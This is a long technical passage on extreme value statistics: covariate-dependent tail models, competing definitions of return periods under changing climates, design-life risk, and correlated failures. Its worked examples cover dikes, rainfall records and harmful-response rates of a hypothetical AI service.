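The binned model overestimates the 100-year return level because it uses the same shape parameter in every bin. The long tail of the mild storms raises this shared parameter, making it too high for the harsh storms, whose tail is much shorter. Adding bins increases the overestimate.

At 1,000 years the pooled model fails because the mild storms now determine the answer, and too few of them pass its threshold in a 20-year record. Raising the threshold can't help, since that removes mild storms first. The binned model is fitted to the largest storms of every bin, which include some mild ones. Its shape is still wrong, but the fitted scales partly compensate.

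A common shape can also make the estimate too low. When the mild conditions had the shorter tail, they pulled the common shape down, although they contributed nothing to the return level. The same happens in the running example because category C, which has the heavy tail, supplies only 5% of the responses above the threshold. If all three categories shared the average shape of those responses, 0.013, and each kept its own mean excess, the estimated risk at the harm level would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the correct value.

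Mackay and Jonathan suggest comparing the fitted tail with the data in each bin. If the model overestimates the tail in some bins and underestimates it in others, the shape probably varies between bins, and a more flexible model may be appropriate. This check needs enough large events in the bin that matters, and a rare category with a heavy tail may not have them.

### Letting the shape vary

The obvious remedy is to let the shape depend on the covariate too. Tendijck, Randell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Practical non-stationary extreme value analysis of peaks over threshold*, using smooth curves for both tail parameters. They simulated 16 wave climates with features of the North Sea, such as directions that storms rarely come from. Each data set had 1,000 storms, and the target was the level with a return period 1,000 times the length of the record, which is like estimating a 10,000-year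 storm from ten years of data.

A penalty again controls how quickly the curves may change, and its strength depends on the cross-validation. Tendijck and colleagues compared a single division of the data into ten groups with 50 random divisions into two halves. Using halves gave smoother curves and return levels that were too low on average. Using ten groups gave more variable curves and higher return levels, especially with a predictive return level, which averages over parameter uncertainty. That combination had little bias over the 16 climates but a larger variance.

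"Aggregate risk measures from extreme value models with covariates" fitted the pooled model, which ignores direction, once to all 1,000 storms and once to the largest 100. It then regressed the logarithm of the absolute error on the modelling choices, with a ten-group covariate model as the reference. Pooling all the storms clearly increased the error, with a t-statistic of 6.5 against a significance threshold of 3. For the largest 100 storms the t-statistic was −0.2, so the pooled model did about as well as the reference, although its estimates varied more than those of the best covariate models. Using halves in the cross-validation had a t-statistic of 7.6, so a poor setting for the penalty could increase the error as clearly as ignoring direction.

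The choice of climate mattered more than any of this, with t-statistics of up to 20.7. In one of the worst cases, the upper limit of storm severity changed quickly around one direction, and the fitted curves smoothed the change away. Averaging conditional tails can't restore a peak that the conditional model has flattened, so the overall return level was too low as well. In another climate there were so few storms from around 270° that the parameter estimates there had to rely on data from neighbouring directions. This had little effect on the overall return level because storms from there hardly contributed to it.

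Tendijck and colleagues conclude that a pooled model is reasonable only with a high threshold, and warn that the ranking of methods depends on the climate. Mackay and Jonathan's example of a climate where mild storms have a heavy tail shows why even a high threshold is not always enough.

### An example of the averaging step

Analysts in the 2023 data competition faced this choice with a single data set when they estimated a 200-year level. The scoring ignored errors of up to 1% and penalised larger underestimates nine times as heavily as larger overestimates. Belzile and colleagues first submitted a maximum likelihood estimate of 189 units and ranked badly. They also fitted a pooled tail to the top 10% of the 21,000 daily values, and the best answer from that fit under this scoring was 198.

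Their final answer came from a model whose threshold depended on all the covariates and whose scale and shape depended only on the season. They averaged the probability of staying below a level over the covariates of all 21,000 days, weighting each day equally, and got 201.84 by solving their equation for the annual maximum with m = 300 and T = 200.

The estimate of 201.84 is close to the pooled estimate of 198, but this is weak evidence for either. Belzile and colleagues explain that the poor ranking made them suspect an underestimate, so they favoured models with higher return levels, which led them to models close to the pooled estimate. In a later comparison of seven covariate models at four thresholds, the estimates ranged from 181.5 to 239.6. One of these models had the same covariates in the scale and shape as the submitted model, and changing only its threshold moved the estimate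 from 181.5 to 202.0.

Missing data added to the uncertainty. About 12% of the days lacked at least one covariate, and the team had filled each gap with a single imputed value. When they later tried several imputations, the return levels were much higher. A pooled model avoids this problem because it does not use covariates.

### Estimates for a different mix of conditions

So neither method is more accurate in general, and Mackay and Jonathan accept that a pooled model may be sufficient when the analyst needs only the overall return level. But a pooled estimate applies only to the mix of conditions in the data. If the mix changes, the analyst needs new data or some way of reweighting the old data. With a covariate model, the analyst can keep the conditional tails and replace the weights w(x) in the average.

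Suppose the developers in the running example test their service on a million requests, deliberately drawing 40% from category A, 40% from B and 20% from C. The marginal risk at the harm level for this mix is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 75,000. C makes up only 0.1% of the actual traffic, so even a perfect pooled estimate would be about 190 times too high for that traffic. Weighting the three conditional risks by the traffic shares gives the correct value, 7.1 × 10⁻⁸.

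The deliberate mix also makes the estimate for category C much more precise. It yields about 2,000 responses from C above the threshold, compared with about 10 from a million requests drawn in proportion to traffic. By the standard error formula, the uncertainty in C's shape falls from 0.40 to 0.03. Developers who know which category is dangerous can therefore test it heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards, which a pooled model does not allow.

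Reweighting requires the tail within each category to stay the same when the mix changes, which fails if C contains hidden conditions whose proportions also shift. A category absent from the data has no estimated conditional tail to reweight. Each conditional estimate must also be accurate, because errors that cancel under the old weights need not cancel under the new ones. For example, a binned model with a common shape could give a good overall return level for the observed mix but a poor one when the heavy-tailed category grows.

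## Return periods and return levels under changing conditions

When the covariate is the calendar year, the mix of conditions always changes, because a new structure will stand only in future years, which the record does not cover. If the distribution of the annual maximum also changes, the quantile, the expected number of exceedances and the mean waiting time no longer give the same T-year level. Hydrologists and climate scientists have based a separate definition on each.

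### Three definitions

Let p_t(z) be the probability that the highest value of year t exceeds the level z, counting this year as year 0.

The usual reference for effective return levels is *Statistics of Extremes in Hydrology* by Katz, Parlange and Naveau (2002). The effective return level for year t is the quantile z_t that solves p_t(z_t) = 1/T. For a GEV distribution, TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* uses the earlier formula for z(T) but replaces the constant location, scale and shape with that year's values. The effective return level is thus a conditional return level with the year as the covariate. The same definition works for wave direction or any other covariate, whereas a waiting time makes sense only when conditions change over time. If only the location changes, as in the study of US coastal sea levels, the effective return level rises each year by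 the same amount as the location, whatever T is.

The second definition keeps the waiting time. Wigley treated the return period this way in 1988, and Olsen, Lambert and Haimes extended the idea to changing conditions in 1998. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, built a unified framework on this earlier work, using a geometric distribution whose probability changes from one trial to the next. If years are independent, the first exceedance of z comes in year t with probability

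p_t(z)·[1 − p_0(z)]·[1 − p_1(z)]·…·[1 − p_(t−1)(z)],

and the mean wait, counting the year of the exceedance, is

W(z) = 1 + [1 − p_0(z)] + [1 − p_0(z)]·[1 − p_1(z)] + …

Each term is the probability that the wait continues into another year. If the probability p is constant, the sum is again 1/p. In a changing climate, the T-year level is the value z for which W(z) = T.

Parey and co-authors, who studied very high temperatures in France, kept the expected count instead. Their T-year level is the z that solves

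p_0(z) + p_1(z) + … + p_(T−1)(z) = 1.

Like the waiting time, this gives one fixed level for a period that starts now, so a builder can use it directly.

In *Interpretation of Return Levels Under a Changing Climate*, Walter (2008) applied the waiting-time and expected-count definitions to a river's annual peak flows and found the two definitions "far from equivalent".

### A 100-year level with a rising probability

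If the water has a 1% probability of exceeding a given level this year, and this probability rises by 0.02 percentage points a year, then the probability in year t is p_t = 0.01 + 0.0002t. In year 50 it is 2%, so today's 100-year level will then be the effective 50-year level. The expected number of exceedances over the next N years is 0.01N + 0.0001N(N − 1), which reaches one after about 62 years. The mean waiting time until the first exceedance is about 55 years. An engineer could therefore correctly call this a 100-year, 62-year or 55-year level, depending on the definition of return period.

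When probabilities rise, the mean wait is shorter than the time it takes for the expected count to reach one, because the rise mainly shortens the long waits, which contribute a great deal to the mean. The order reverses when probabilities fall.

A designer usually works in the opposite direction, starting with T = 100 and finding the level. This requires an assumption about how the trend affects other levels. The simplest assumption is that floods become more frequent but not larger, so the probabilities of all rare levels grow in the same proportion, here by 2% of today's value each year. The next table shows which of today's return levels would then be the 100-year level.

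| Definition of the 100-year level | Return period at today's probability | Chance of an exceedance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective level for this year | 100 years | 87% |
| One expected exceedance in 100 years | 199 years | 63% |
| Mean wait of 100 years | 243 years | 56% |
| Effective level for the last of the 100 years | 298 years | 49% |

The definitions give levels that are closer together in height. If the tail is exponential, the three higher levels lie 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 scale units above today's 100-year level. A positive shape parameter would spread them further apart.

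In the running example, return periods can be measured in requests to the AI service instead of years. Suppose that category C grows steadily from 0.1% to 1% of the traffic over the deployment period of 10 million requests, while category B shrinks by the same amount. The marginal risk at the harm level is initially one in 14 million, so the expected number of harmful responses over the period would be 0.7 if the traffic mix stayed the same. With the growth in C, the expected number is 3.7 over the full period and reaches one after 4.7 million requests. If the growth continued until the first harmful response, the mean wait for that response would be 4.1 million requests. The developers could not have learned this from the initial return period, even though the tail within each category stays the same.

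### What happens after the structure is gone

The mean waiting time until the first exceedance depends partly on years when the structure no longer exists. Suppose a wall will stand for 50 years, and its top is at the level with an annual exceedance probability of 1% today. Water has a 53% chance of overtopping the wall in that time. In the other 47% of cases, the first exceedance comes later, and the mean includes these long waits.

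The mean wait is 55 years if the probability keeps rising after year 50, about 61 years if it stays at 2%, and about 84 years if it drops back to 1%. The wall and its risk are the same in all three cases, so the difference in mean wait has no bearing on how high to build the wall.

Where conditions improve, the mean wait for an exceedance may be infinite. If today's annual probability of 1% fell by 2% of its value each year, the chance that an exceedance ever happened would be about 39%. The mean wait would then be infinite, even though the wall could overflow next year. The expected number of exceedances over all future time would be only 0.5, so it would never reach one.

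The expected-count definition ignores years beyond T. However, if exceedances are rare in each year and years are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance within the T years is always about 63%, as in an unchanging climate. Someone who finds this far too high for a dam has to choose a T longer than the dam's life, and the calculation then again includes years after its demolition.

In an unchanging climate, a structure designed for a 50-year life with a 5% chance of failure must withstand the 975-year level. With the trend in the table, today's 1,450-year level would be enough to keep that chance at 5% over the 50 years. The level with one expected exceedance in the next 975 years would be much higher, equal to today's 10,500-year level, because this definition extends the trend over all 975 years.

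The effective return level avoids this extrapolation, but it changes every year. Structures such as dikes can't be rebuilt every year, so the designer has to choose which year's level to build to. If risks are rising, the level for the last year of the structure's life is the strictest, and building to it keeps the yearly probability of exceedance at or below 1/T throughout. This is a reasonable rule for an authority that wants to protect people equally in every year. It doesn't determine how likely the structure is to fail over its whole life, since that also depends on how long the structure is used and how the yearly probability reaches its final value.

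### Serinaldi's case against return periods

Serinaldi (2015), in *Dismissing return periods!*, proposes giving up the return period. He considers it prone to misunderstanding even in an unchanging climate and thinks extending it to changing conditions adds misconceptions. He recommends using the probability of exceedance and the risk of failure over a stated design life instead.

Every version of the return period is one divided by an average yearly probability of exceedance. Under the expected-count definition, the yearly probabilities over T years sum to one (Parey's equation), so their plain average is 1/T. The mean waiting time is the reciprocal of a weighted average, in which each year's weight is proportional to the chance that no exceedance has occurred before it. In the example, the plain average is 1.6% over the 62 years in which the expected count reaches one, and the weighted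 average is 1.8%. The effective return period puts all the weight on a single year.

Converting an average probability into a number of years adds no information, and it hides the choice of weights. A reader who learns that a wall protects against the 100-year flood cannot tell which years went into the average. Once the designer has chosen the years and has a probability for each, the chance of at least one failure is no harder to calculate than a return period.

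Return periods are still used partly because design codes contain them. Building codes refer to the 50-year wind speed, and flood defences have target return periods between 500 and 10,000 years, depending on what a flood would destroy. Engineers must show compliance in these terms, and existing standards can stay in use if a new definition reduces to the old one when conditions are constant. Familiarity also has some value, although it means people will read a new kind of return period as if it were the old kind.

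Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, try to keep the simple formula. They calculate the return period in year t as 1/p_t, as though that year's conditions were permanent, and ask how slowly conditions must change for this to be accurate. They call a process weakly non-stationary if its return period changes by at most *a* years per year. From this limit they derive the largest permitted changes in the location and scale of a GEV distribution, or in the frequency and mean size of floods in a Poisson model.

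They measure the error against the mean waiting time and find that it is about 5% when a = 0.05. If the return period falls linearly from T_0 by a years per year, the probability of t years without an exceedance is about (1 − at/T_0)^(1/a). Integrating this over t gives a mean wait of T_0/(1 + a), so the simple formula overstates the wait by the fraction a, which is 5% here.

This condition is strict. With a = 0.05, a return period of 100 years may fall by only 5 years in a century. In the example above, it initially falls by two years every year, and the simple formula's estimate of 100 years is 82% too long. Several of their illustrations use a = 1. If the probability rises linearly and just meets that limit at the start, the mean wait for a level with a nominal return period of 100 years is only about 66 years. For a falling return period, their limits also stop applying after (T_0 − 1)/a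 years, which is 24 years for a 25-year level with a = 1.

Calvani and Perona justify the method partly by the time needed to compute the full series, which may have tens to thousands of terms. This is a weak argument, because a computer adds a few thousand terms almost instantly. The condition is more useful for identifying cases where the choice between definitions hardly matters. When a return period of 100 years falls by 0.05 years a year, the mean wait is about 95 years and the expected count reaches one after about 98 years. An engineer can then keep the familiar return period without misleading anyone much. The condition is of little help when the change is fast enough to be the reason for the analysis.

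### Whether to model the change at all

All these definitions require a probability for every future year, which Calvani and Perona assume is known. Hydrologists disagree about whether anyone can estimate these probabilities well enough to use. In 2008, Milly and co-authors wrote in *Science* that "stationarity is dead" because climate change was altering the water cycle everywhere. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis responded in 2014 with a paper subtitled *Stationarity is immortal!* In 2015, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues replied to them and other critics in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*.

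Part of the dispute is about what "stationarity" refers to. A process is stationary if its joint probability distribution does not change over time. Milly and colleagues write a changing process as Z = a + bz, where a and b follow a definite course over time and z is random and stationary. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis had insisted that any hydrological model needs a stationary random component. Milly and colleagues agree and identify this component as z. When they declared stationarity dead, they meant the stationarity of quantities such as annual streamflow, which correspond to Z.

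The disagreement about estimation is more serious. River flows have long memory, so a stationary river can have several wet decades in a row that look like a trend. A model with a trend also has more parameters, which makes its estimates more variable. Milly and colleagues concede both points.

Suppose an analyst has n = 50 independent annual maxima that scatter around a straight line with standard deviation d, and fits the line by least squares. The standard error of the slope is d/√[n(n² − 1)/12], or about 0.01d a year. The estimated mean 50 years after the record ends has a standard error of 0.74d. If the analyst assumes no trend, the standard error is only 0.14d, but any real trend biases the estimate. The two methods have equal expected squared error when the true slope is one standard error in size, and ignoring the trend is better when the slope is smaller.

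With Gumbel maxima, a slope large enough to double the probability of a rare flood within 50 years is about 1.1 standard errors, so estimating this trend from the record is barely better than ignoring it. A significance test at the 5% level would detect the trend in about one in five such records, and dependence between years would usually make this worse. The critics are therefore right that a trend fitted to one river's record may add more error than it removes, but a trend that doubles the risk can also easily go undetected.

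Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, examined the extra uncertainty in real data by adding confidence intervals to the estimates from three published analyses, of Little Sugar Creek in Charlotte, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in Trenton. They concluded that when analysts choose the form of a trend only because it fits the record, uncertainty about that form can cancel any gain in accuracy for extreme levels. A wrong choice can easily produce physically inconsistent results.

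The form of the trend matters most when a return period extends into the distant future. A yearly probability of 1% now can reach 2% in year 50 through either a linear increase or a doubling every 50 years. By year 150, it would be 4% under the linear trend and 8% under the doubling. Data from the past 50 years would hardly be enough to tell the two trends apart.

Serinaldi and Kilsby would use a nonstationary model only if the change has a well-defined mechanism that can be expected to hold throughout the design life. Otherwise they prefer a stationary model with wider uncertainty that allows for long memory. Hydrologists have long dealt with changes that have well-defined mechanisms. As Milly and colleagues note, deforestation, urban growth and dams all change river flows, and engineers can project the effects with methods tested on other catchments. Engineers cannot test projections of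 climate change in the same way, because there is no second planet to test them on.

Milly and colleagues nevertheless think that planners should not treat an uncertain trend as zero. Basic physics implies that warming affects the water cycle, and the effect is growing over the decades that dams are built to last. They want to combine theory, climate models, observations and expert judgment, and never proposed estimating the trend from the historical record alone. They also point out that missing a real trend has consequences too. In their view, even a stationary model with wider uncertainty for the future is non-stationary, because the assumed distribution differs between past and future.

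Both sides reject extrapolating a line through one river's record, and both want the uncertainty stated. They disagree about what to assume when the physics gives the direction of a change but not its size. A wider stationary distribution is reasonable if the change could go either way, but if the evidence points to higher floods, a distribution centred on the past average is centred too low. In the calculation for the 50-year record, ignoring the trend works better only because the slope is estimated so poorly. Information from outside the record, such as a regional trend or a physical model, can reduce that error enough to make a much smaller trend worth including.

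## Risk over a design life

Serinaldi's replacement for the return period is the risk of failure over a stated design life. If the years are independent, this design-life risk, the probability of at least one exceedance of the level z in N years, is

R(z) = 1 − [1 − p_0(z)]·[1 − p_1(z)]·…·[1 − p_(N−1)(z)].

When the probability p is constant, this reduces to the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. The trials can also be requests to an AI service, in which case the design life is the deployment period.

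Let Λ be the expected number of exceedances, which is the sum of the N probabilities. Each factor 1 − p is at most exp(−p), so the product is at most exp(−Λ) and the risk is at least 1 − exp(−Λ). The risk can't be greater than Λ, because the chance of at least one event never exceeds the expected number of events. If Λ is 0.05, the risk lies between 4.9% and 5%. Only the lower limit requires the trials to be independent. When every probability is small, 1 − exp(−Λ) is almost exact.

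### The Design Life Level

A designer choosing a height needs the inverse calculation. Rootzén and Katz propose the Design Life Level, which is the level whose design-life risk over stated years equals a chosen value. They express it with both the years and the risk, as in "the 2015–2064 5% highest water level".

In their dike example, the location and scale of the yearly highest water level each grow by 0.002 a year from 2015. The height with a 5% risk of being exceeded at least once from 2015 to 2064 is then 11.5 metres. If the 2015 climate persisted, it would be 10.9 metres, but under the trend a dike of that height would have a risk of about 6.5%. A dike built fifty years later would have to be more than a metre higher to keep the risk at 5%, so the required height depends on when the design life starts as well as how long it is.

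| Years in use | Design-life risk | Design Life Level | Mean wait if the trend continues | Mean wait if the trend stops after the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2064 | 5% | 11.5 m | 251 years | 788 years |
| 2015–2064 | 1% | 15.2 m | 431 years | 3,839 years |
| 2065–2114 | 5% | 12.6 m | 262 years | 1,008 years |
| 2065–2114 | 1% | 16.6 m | 453 years | 5,002 years |

The waiting times again depend heavily on years after the structure is gone, and they understate differences in safety. For the period from 2015, the 15.2-metre dike has one-fifth the risk of the 11.5-metre dike, but its mean waiting time is only 1.7 times as long if the trend continues.

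Calculating the Design Life Level does not require a formula for the maximum. Byun and Hamlet (2020), in *A risk-based analytical framework for quantifying non-stationary flood risks*, simulate a large collection of future extremes from climate projections and hydrological models, then take the Design Life Level as a quantile of the simulated values. They apply this method to a hypothetical levee in the Wabash basin in Indiana.

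Rootzén and Katz say that the best choice of acceptable risk depends on costs and benefits over the whole design life, and that political and legal constraints may hinder adoption of their approach. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* avoids this choice by taking the risk from existing practice. A wind farm designed for a 1% yearly chance of failure survives 30 years with probability 0.99^30, or about 0.74. The paper's equivalent design level is the wave height that has the same probability of not being exceeded during those 360 months. In an unchanging climate it equals the 100-year level, so the method preserves the existing standard, including its 26% chance of an exceedance during the farm's life.

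When failure depends on several variables at once, such as wave height and period, there is no single level to solve for. *Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) therefore draws a boundary around combinations of conditions and considers the time until conditions enter a failure region outside it. A designer can require a minimum mean for this time, or can limit design-life risk by requiring a minimum probability of surviving a stated period.

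### Estimates from two records

Rootzén and Katz also apply their measure to Manjimup, Western Australia, where extreme winter rainfall has been decreasing. They fitted a GEV distribution to the largest daily rainfall of each winter from 1930 to 2004. They tried linear trends in all three parameters and kept only the one in the location parameter, which falls by about 0.17 mm a year. The 5% level for 2011 to 2060 is 121 mm, with a standard error of 36 mm.

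The delta method gives the standard error of the level by treating the level as a linear function of the parameters near their estimates. If g is the vector of derivatives of the level with respect to the parameters, and V is the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates, then the variance of the level is approximately gᵀVg. A computer finds the derivatives by changing each parameter slightly and recalculating the level.

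Most of the error at Manjimup comes from the shape parameter, estimated as 0.15 with a standard error of 0.09. With the other parameters fixed, a shape of 0.06 gives a level of about 93 mm and a shape of 0.24 gives about 165 mm. The trend during the design life matters much less. If the climate of 2011 persisted, the fitted parameters would give about 125 mm, 4 mm more than with the trend.

The estimates of 93 and 165 mm are not symmetric around 121 mm, but the delta method assumes symmetric errors. An interval of two standard errors on either side would run from 49 to 193 mm. The lower limit is far too low to be a 5% level, because the fitted model gives about a 98% chance of exceeding 49 mm at least once during the fifty years.

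The second record, from Fort Collins, Colorado, gives the lowest daily minimum temperature of each winter, and high values indicate unusually warm winters. The 10% level for 2021 to 2100 is 24°F. The chance that a whole winter stays above 24°F is negligible in 2021 but 2.1% in 2100. A constant yearly risk with the same 80-year total would be 0.13%, a sixteenth of the 2100 value. Under the model, the design-life risk of 10% is correct for the whole period, but it does not describe the risk in a typical year.

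The standard error assumes the model is right, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the form of the trend. Differences between climate models add further uncertainty. In the French study of the eastern English Channel, four of the eight climate models suggest no long-term change in extreme waves. One shows an increase under a low-emission scenario and a decrease under a high-emission one.

Rootzén and Katz give no general rule for handling such uncertainty. They suggest varying the assumptions, accepting less risk when the model is doubtful, and planning from the start for later changes to the structure. They don't say how much less risk to accept. Planning for changes is more useful because it reduces the harm if the estimate is wrong.

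### The time to first failure

A design-life risk applies to one period. Calculating it for periods of every length gives the probability distribution of the time to first failure. Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, recommend replacing the average return period with reliability, the probability of no failure over the planning period. They recommend this even when conditions do not change, because an average return period does not account for the planning period.

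Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, apply the mathematics that medicine uses for survival times. The hazard function h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among structures that have not yet failed. Its integral from 0 to t is the cumulative hazard H(t), and the probability of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp[−H(t)].

The design-life risk for a life of length N is 1 − S(N), and the density of the failure time is h(t)·S(t). When the hazard is constant, this density is highest at the start and falls exponentially. A strong upward trend turns it into a nearly symmetric hump, so the mean no longer determines the distribution.

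They set h(t) equal to the exceedance probability p_t, which makes H(t) the expected number of exceedances. The survival probability exp(−H(t)) is then accurate for rare events but too high when p_t is large. For example, if p_t is 0.5, the chance of surviving one period is 0.5, but exp(−0.5) is 0.61. Dell'Aira and colleagues integrate a continuously varying rate over each year to obtain that year's exceedance probability, which connects the continuous and yearly calculations.

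In Read and Vogel's main example, the sizes of events follow a generalized Pareto distribution whose scale grows by 10% every ten periods. A structure built for the 500-period event would have a 90% chance of surviving 50 periods if nothing changed. With the trend, their formula puts that chance at about 10%. The expected number of exceedances reaches one after about 36 periods instead of 500, and 333 after 500 periods. Extending a trend indefinitely is dangerous, since after 500 periods events would be 117 times as large as at the start. Read and Vogel themselves say that a trend that continues throughout is perhaps a "worst case".

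The drop in survival also depends on the tail Read and Vogel chose. In this example the standard deviation of event sizes is 0.75 times the mean, which corresponds to a shape parameter of −0.39 and a finite upper limit. The structure's design level is 91% of that limit, so even modest growth in the scale parameter makes exceedances much more common. They find that a given trend has a larger effect on less variable hazards, which they acknowledge may seem counterintuitive.

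The generalized Pareto formula explains this result. A small relative increase in the scale σ causes a relative increase in the exceedance probability that is (y/σ)/(1 + ξy/σ) times as large, where y is the excess above the threshold. At the 500-period level, this multiple is 26 for a shape of −0.39, 6.2 for an exponential tail and 3.7 for a shape of 0.18. A heavy tail already makes very large events fairly likely, so making every event slightly larger raises the risk by a smaller proportion. The heavy-tailed hazard may still be the more dangerous one, because the multiples describe only relative changes.

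### A deployment with a changing mix

In the AI example, the design-life risk rises from 51% to 98% when category C grows steadily from 0.1% to 1% of the traffic over the ten million requests. The growth is the same as before, except that C displaces category A instead of B, which hardly changes the results.

| | Constant mix | Growing category C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful responses in the whole period | 0.71 | 3.7 |
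| Design-life risk | 51% | 98% |
| Expected harmful responses in the first tenth | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Expected harmful responses in the last tenth | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Requests until the accumulated risk reaches 5% | 720,000 | 580,000 |
| Severity with a 5% design-life risk | 55 | 83 |

C's share of requests averages 0.55% over the period. Multiplying this average by C's conditional risk and by ten million requests gives nearly the entire expected count. The timing of C's growth affects the count only through this average, so the count would be much higher if C reached 1% early and stayed there.

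The last row is the counterpart of Rootzén and Katz's Design Life Level. If that level rises for a dike, engineers have to build the dike higher. The developers of the service can't change the level at which a response becomes harmful, so they have to reduce the probability of reaching it or the number of requests. Calculating the risk at a fixed harm level is therefore more useful to them.

Counting harmful responses early in the deployment would give the developers little warning, because they have a 93% chance of seeing none in the first million requests if the mix stays constant and a 90% chance if C's share grows. The change in traffic is easy to see if the service can recognise the categories. About 1,450 of the first million requests would come from C instead of 1,000, and by the end of that million its share would have nearly doubled. The developers should therefore monitor the mix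 and recalculate the risk when it changes, without waiting for harm to occur.

### What the measure leaves out

The assessor chooses the period, and a shorter one makes any system look safer. With the growing mix, the risk is 9.6% over the first million requests and 47% over the last million. The same design-life risk can also mean different yearly risks, since 5% corresponds to a constant yearly probability of 0.21% over 25 years but 0.05% over 100 years. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) treats a design-life level as describing the maximum over a planning period, not as a replacement for the annual exceedance probability.

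Owners may also keep a structure longer than they planned. If the 11.5-metre dike stays in use until 2114 and the trend continues, its risk is about 7.8% in the second fifty years and about 12% over the whole century. The original figure is still correct for 2015 to 2064, but it doesn't cover the added years, so an extension needs a new assessment.

Rootzén and Katz recommend accompanying the single figure with a plot of the chance of exceeding the chosen level in each year of the design life. For the 11.5-metre dike, this chance rises from 0.08% in 2015 to 0.13% in 2064. The plot would reveal the late rise at Fort Collins or in the AI example. It also shows the trend in risk, which matters if use continues beyond the design life. The single figure doesn't show whether risk comes early or late, because the product in the design-life formula is the same in any order. Late risk leaves more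 time for repairs or a better design.

Rootzén and Katz also propose plotting the effective return level for each year. This plot suits systems that people can adjust during use, such as a dam whose water level they control. An AI service is more like a dam than a dike in this respect, because its developers can restrict a category or withdraw the service during the deployment period. Another variant, the bounded yearly risk level, limits the risk in the worst year. However, they regard the probability of failure over the design life as the most informative single quantity.

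A more basic limitation is that design-life risk measures only whether at least one event occurs, not how many. This makes sense if the first event destroys the structure or ends the deployment, but if the service continues after a harmful response, further responses may harm other people. If a safety measure halves the expected number of harmful responses from 7.4 to 3.7, the design-life risk falls only from 99.9% to 98%.

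The expected count is better for comparing systems with such high risks. The problem mostly disappears when the acceptable risk is small and trials are independent. A design-life risk of 5% then implies an expected count of 0.051, so limiting one also limits the other. Neither measure accounts for how much worse an event is than the harm level.

### Limits on successive deployments

Limiting the risk of each deployment doesn't limit the risk of a whole series. Twenty independent deployments that each have a 5% risk of a harmful event have a 64% chance of at least one. To keep the risk of the series at 5%, the risk of each deployment would have to be 0.26%.

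This can happen without anyone making a less safe product. Suppose the developers release a new version of the service every 500,000 requests, with the same tails and the same mix of traffic each time. Each version has a risk of 3.5%, so it passes a 5% limit. After twenty versions and ten million requests, the accumulated risk is 51%, the same as if one version had answered them all. Applying the limit to each deployment separately therefore gives developers an incentive to rename or replace the service often. This matters more for AI than for dikes, because AI developers rename or replace their systems far more often than engineers replace dikes.

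Dikes have the same problem on a longer timescale. In Rootzén and Katz's example, a town could replace the 11.5-metre dike with a 12.6-metre one in 2065. Each dike would meet the 5% standard, but the town's chance of at least one flood over the century would be 9.8%.

A limit per unit of time or per million requests removes the incentive to divide a deployment. All twenty versions in the example have the same risk per request as the single service, so they pass or fail together. Such a limit also makes long and short deployments comparable, but it does not bound the total risk. At a constant yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one event is 9.5% after a century and 63% after a thousand years.

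An endless series of deployments can stay below a fixed total risk only if the individual risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. For example, allowing 2.5% for the first deployment and halving the allowance each time keeps the total below 5%, but leaves the tenth deployment only about 0.005%. This may be far too strict if society can recover from each failure, since a town that repairs its dike can reasonably accept some chance of flooding in every generation. If one failure would permanently harm everyone, the total matters, and people who approve each deployment separately can't control it.

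The same arithmetic applies to simultaneous deployments. Twenty companies could each stay within a limit of 5% a year and still create a 64% yearly chance that at least one of them causes a harmful event. A regulator who wants to limit that chance has to set a combined limit and divide it among the companies.

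## Shared conditions and uncertain parameters

The 64% chance of at least one failure among twenty companies with a 5% risk each holds only if their failures are independent. If all twenty build on the same model and a flaw in that model causes every failure, the chance of any failure is 5%, but all twenty fail when it happens. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

Expected counts add up whatever the dependence, but the chance of at least one event depends on how events go together. A simple identity connects the two measures:

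expected count = (chance of at least one event) × (average number of events when there is at least one).

If the expected count stays fixed, anything that makes events come in groups must lower the chance of seeing any.

### A rate that all trials share

Suppose all requests in a deployment share a condition that nobody observes, such as a fault in the software, and that the requests are independent once the condition is given. Let L be the expected number of harmful responses under that condition. When the individual probabilities are small, the chance of no harmful response is exp(−L). Averaging over the possible conditions gives the design-life risk

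R = 1 − E[exp(−L)],

where E stands for the mean. The function exp(−L) is convex, so its mean is at least exp(−E[L]) by Jensen's inequality. The risk is therefore at most 1 − exp(−E[L]), which is the value for independent trials with the same expected count.

The three-category service has an expected count of 0.71 harmful responses over its ten million requests. If they occur independently, the risk of at least one is 51%. Suppose instead that harmful responses occur only when a certain fault is present, and that the fault has a 10% probability. To keep the same expected count, a faulty deployment must produce 7.1 harmful responses on average. It almost certainly produces at least one, so the risk is about 10%.

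| How harmful responses occur | Expected count | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than one | 0.71 | 71% | 1 |
| Independently | 0.71 | 51% | 1.4 |
| With a gamma-distributed shared rate | 0.71 | 20% | 3.6 |
| Only if a 10% fault is present | 0.71 | 10% | 7.1 |

The gamma distribution in the third row has the same mean and variance as the rate in the fault example but gives twice the risk. The mean and variance of the rate are therefore not enough to determine the design-life risk. The shared-rate formula does not cover the first row, because that case requires one event to prevent others.

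A limit on design-life risk would favour the service that may have a fault, although users of both services can expect the same number of harmful responses. Whether that service is better depends on what the developers do after the first harmful response. In a faulty deployment, this comes on average after 14% of the period and reveals the fault. The developers can then prevent about six more by withdrawing the service. When harmful responses are independent, the developers learn nothing about later ones from the first. They also learn more from an early run without harmful responses when a fault is possible. A million requests without one lower the probability of a fault from 10% to about 5%.

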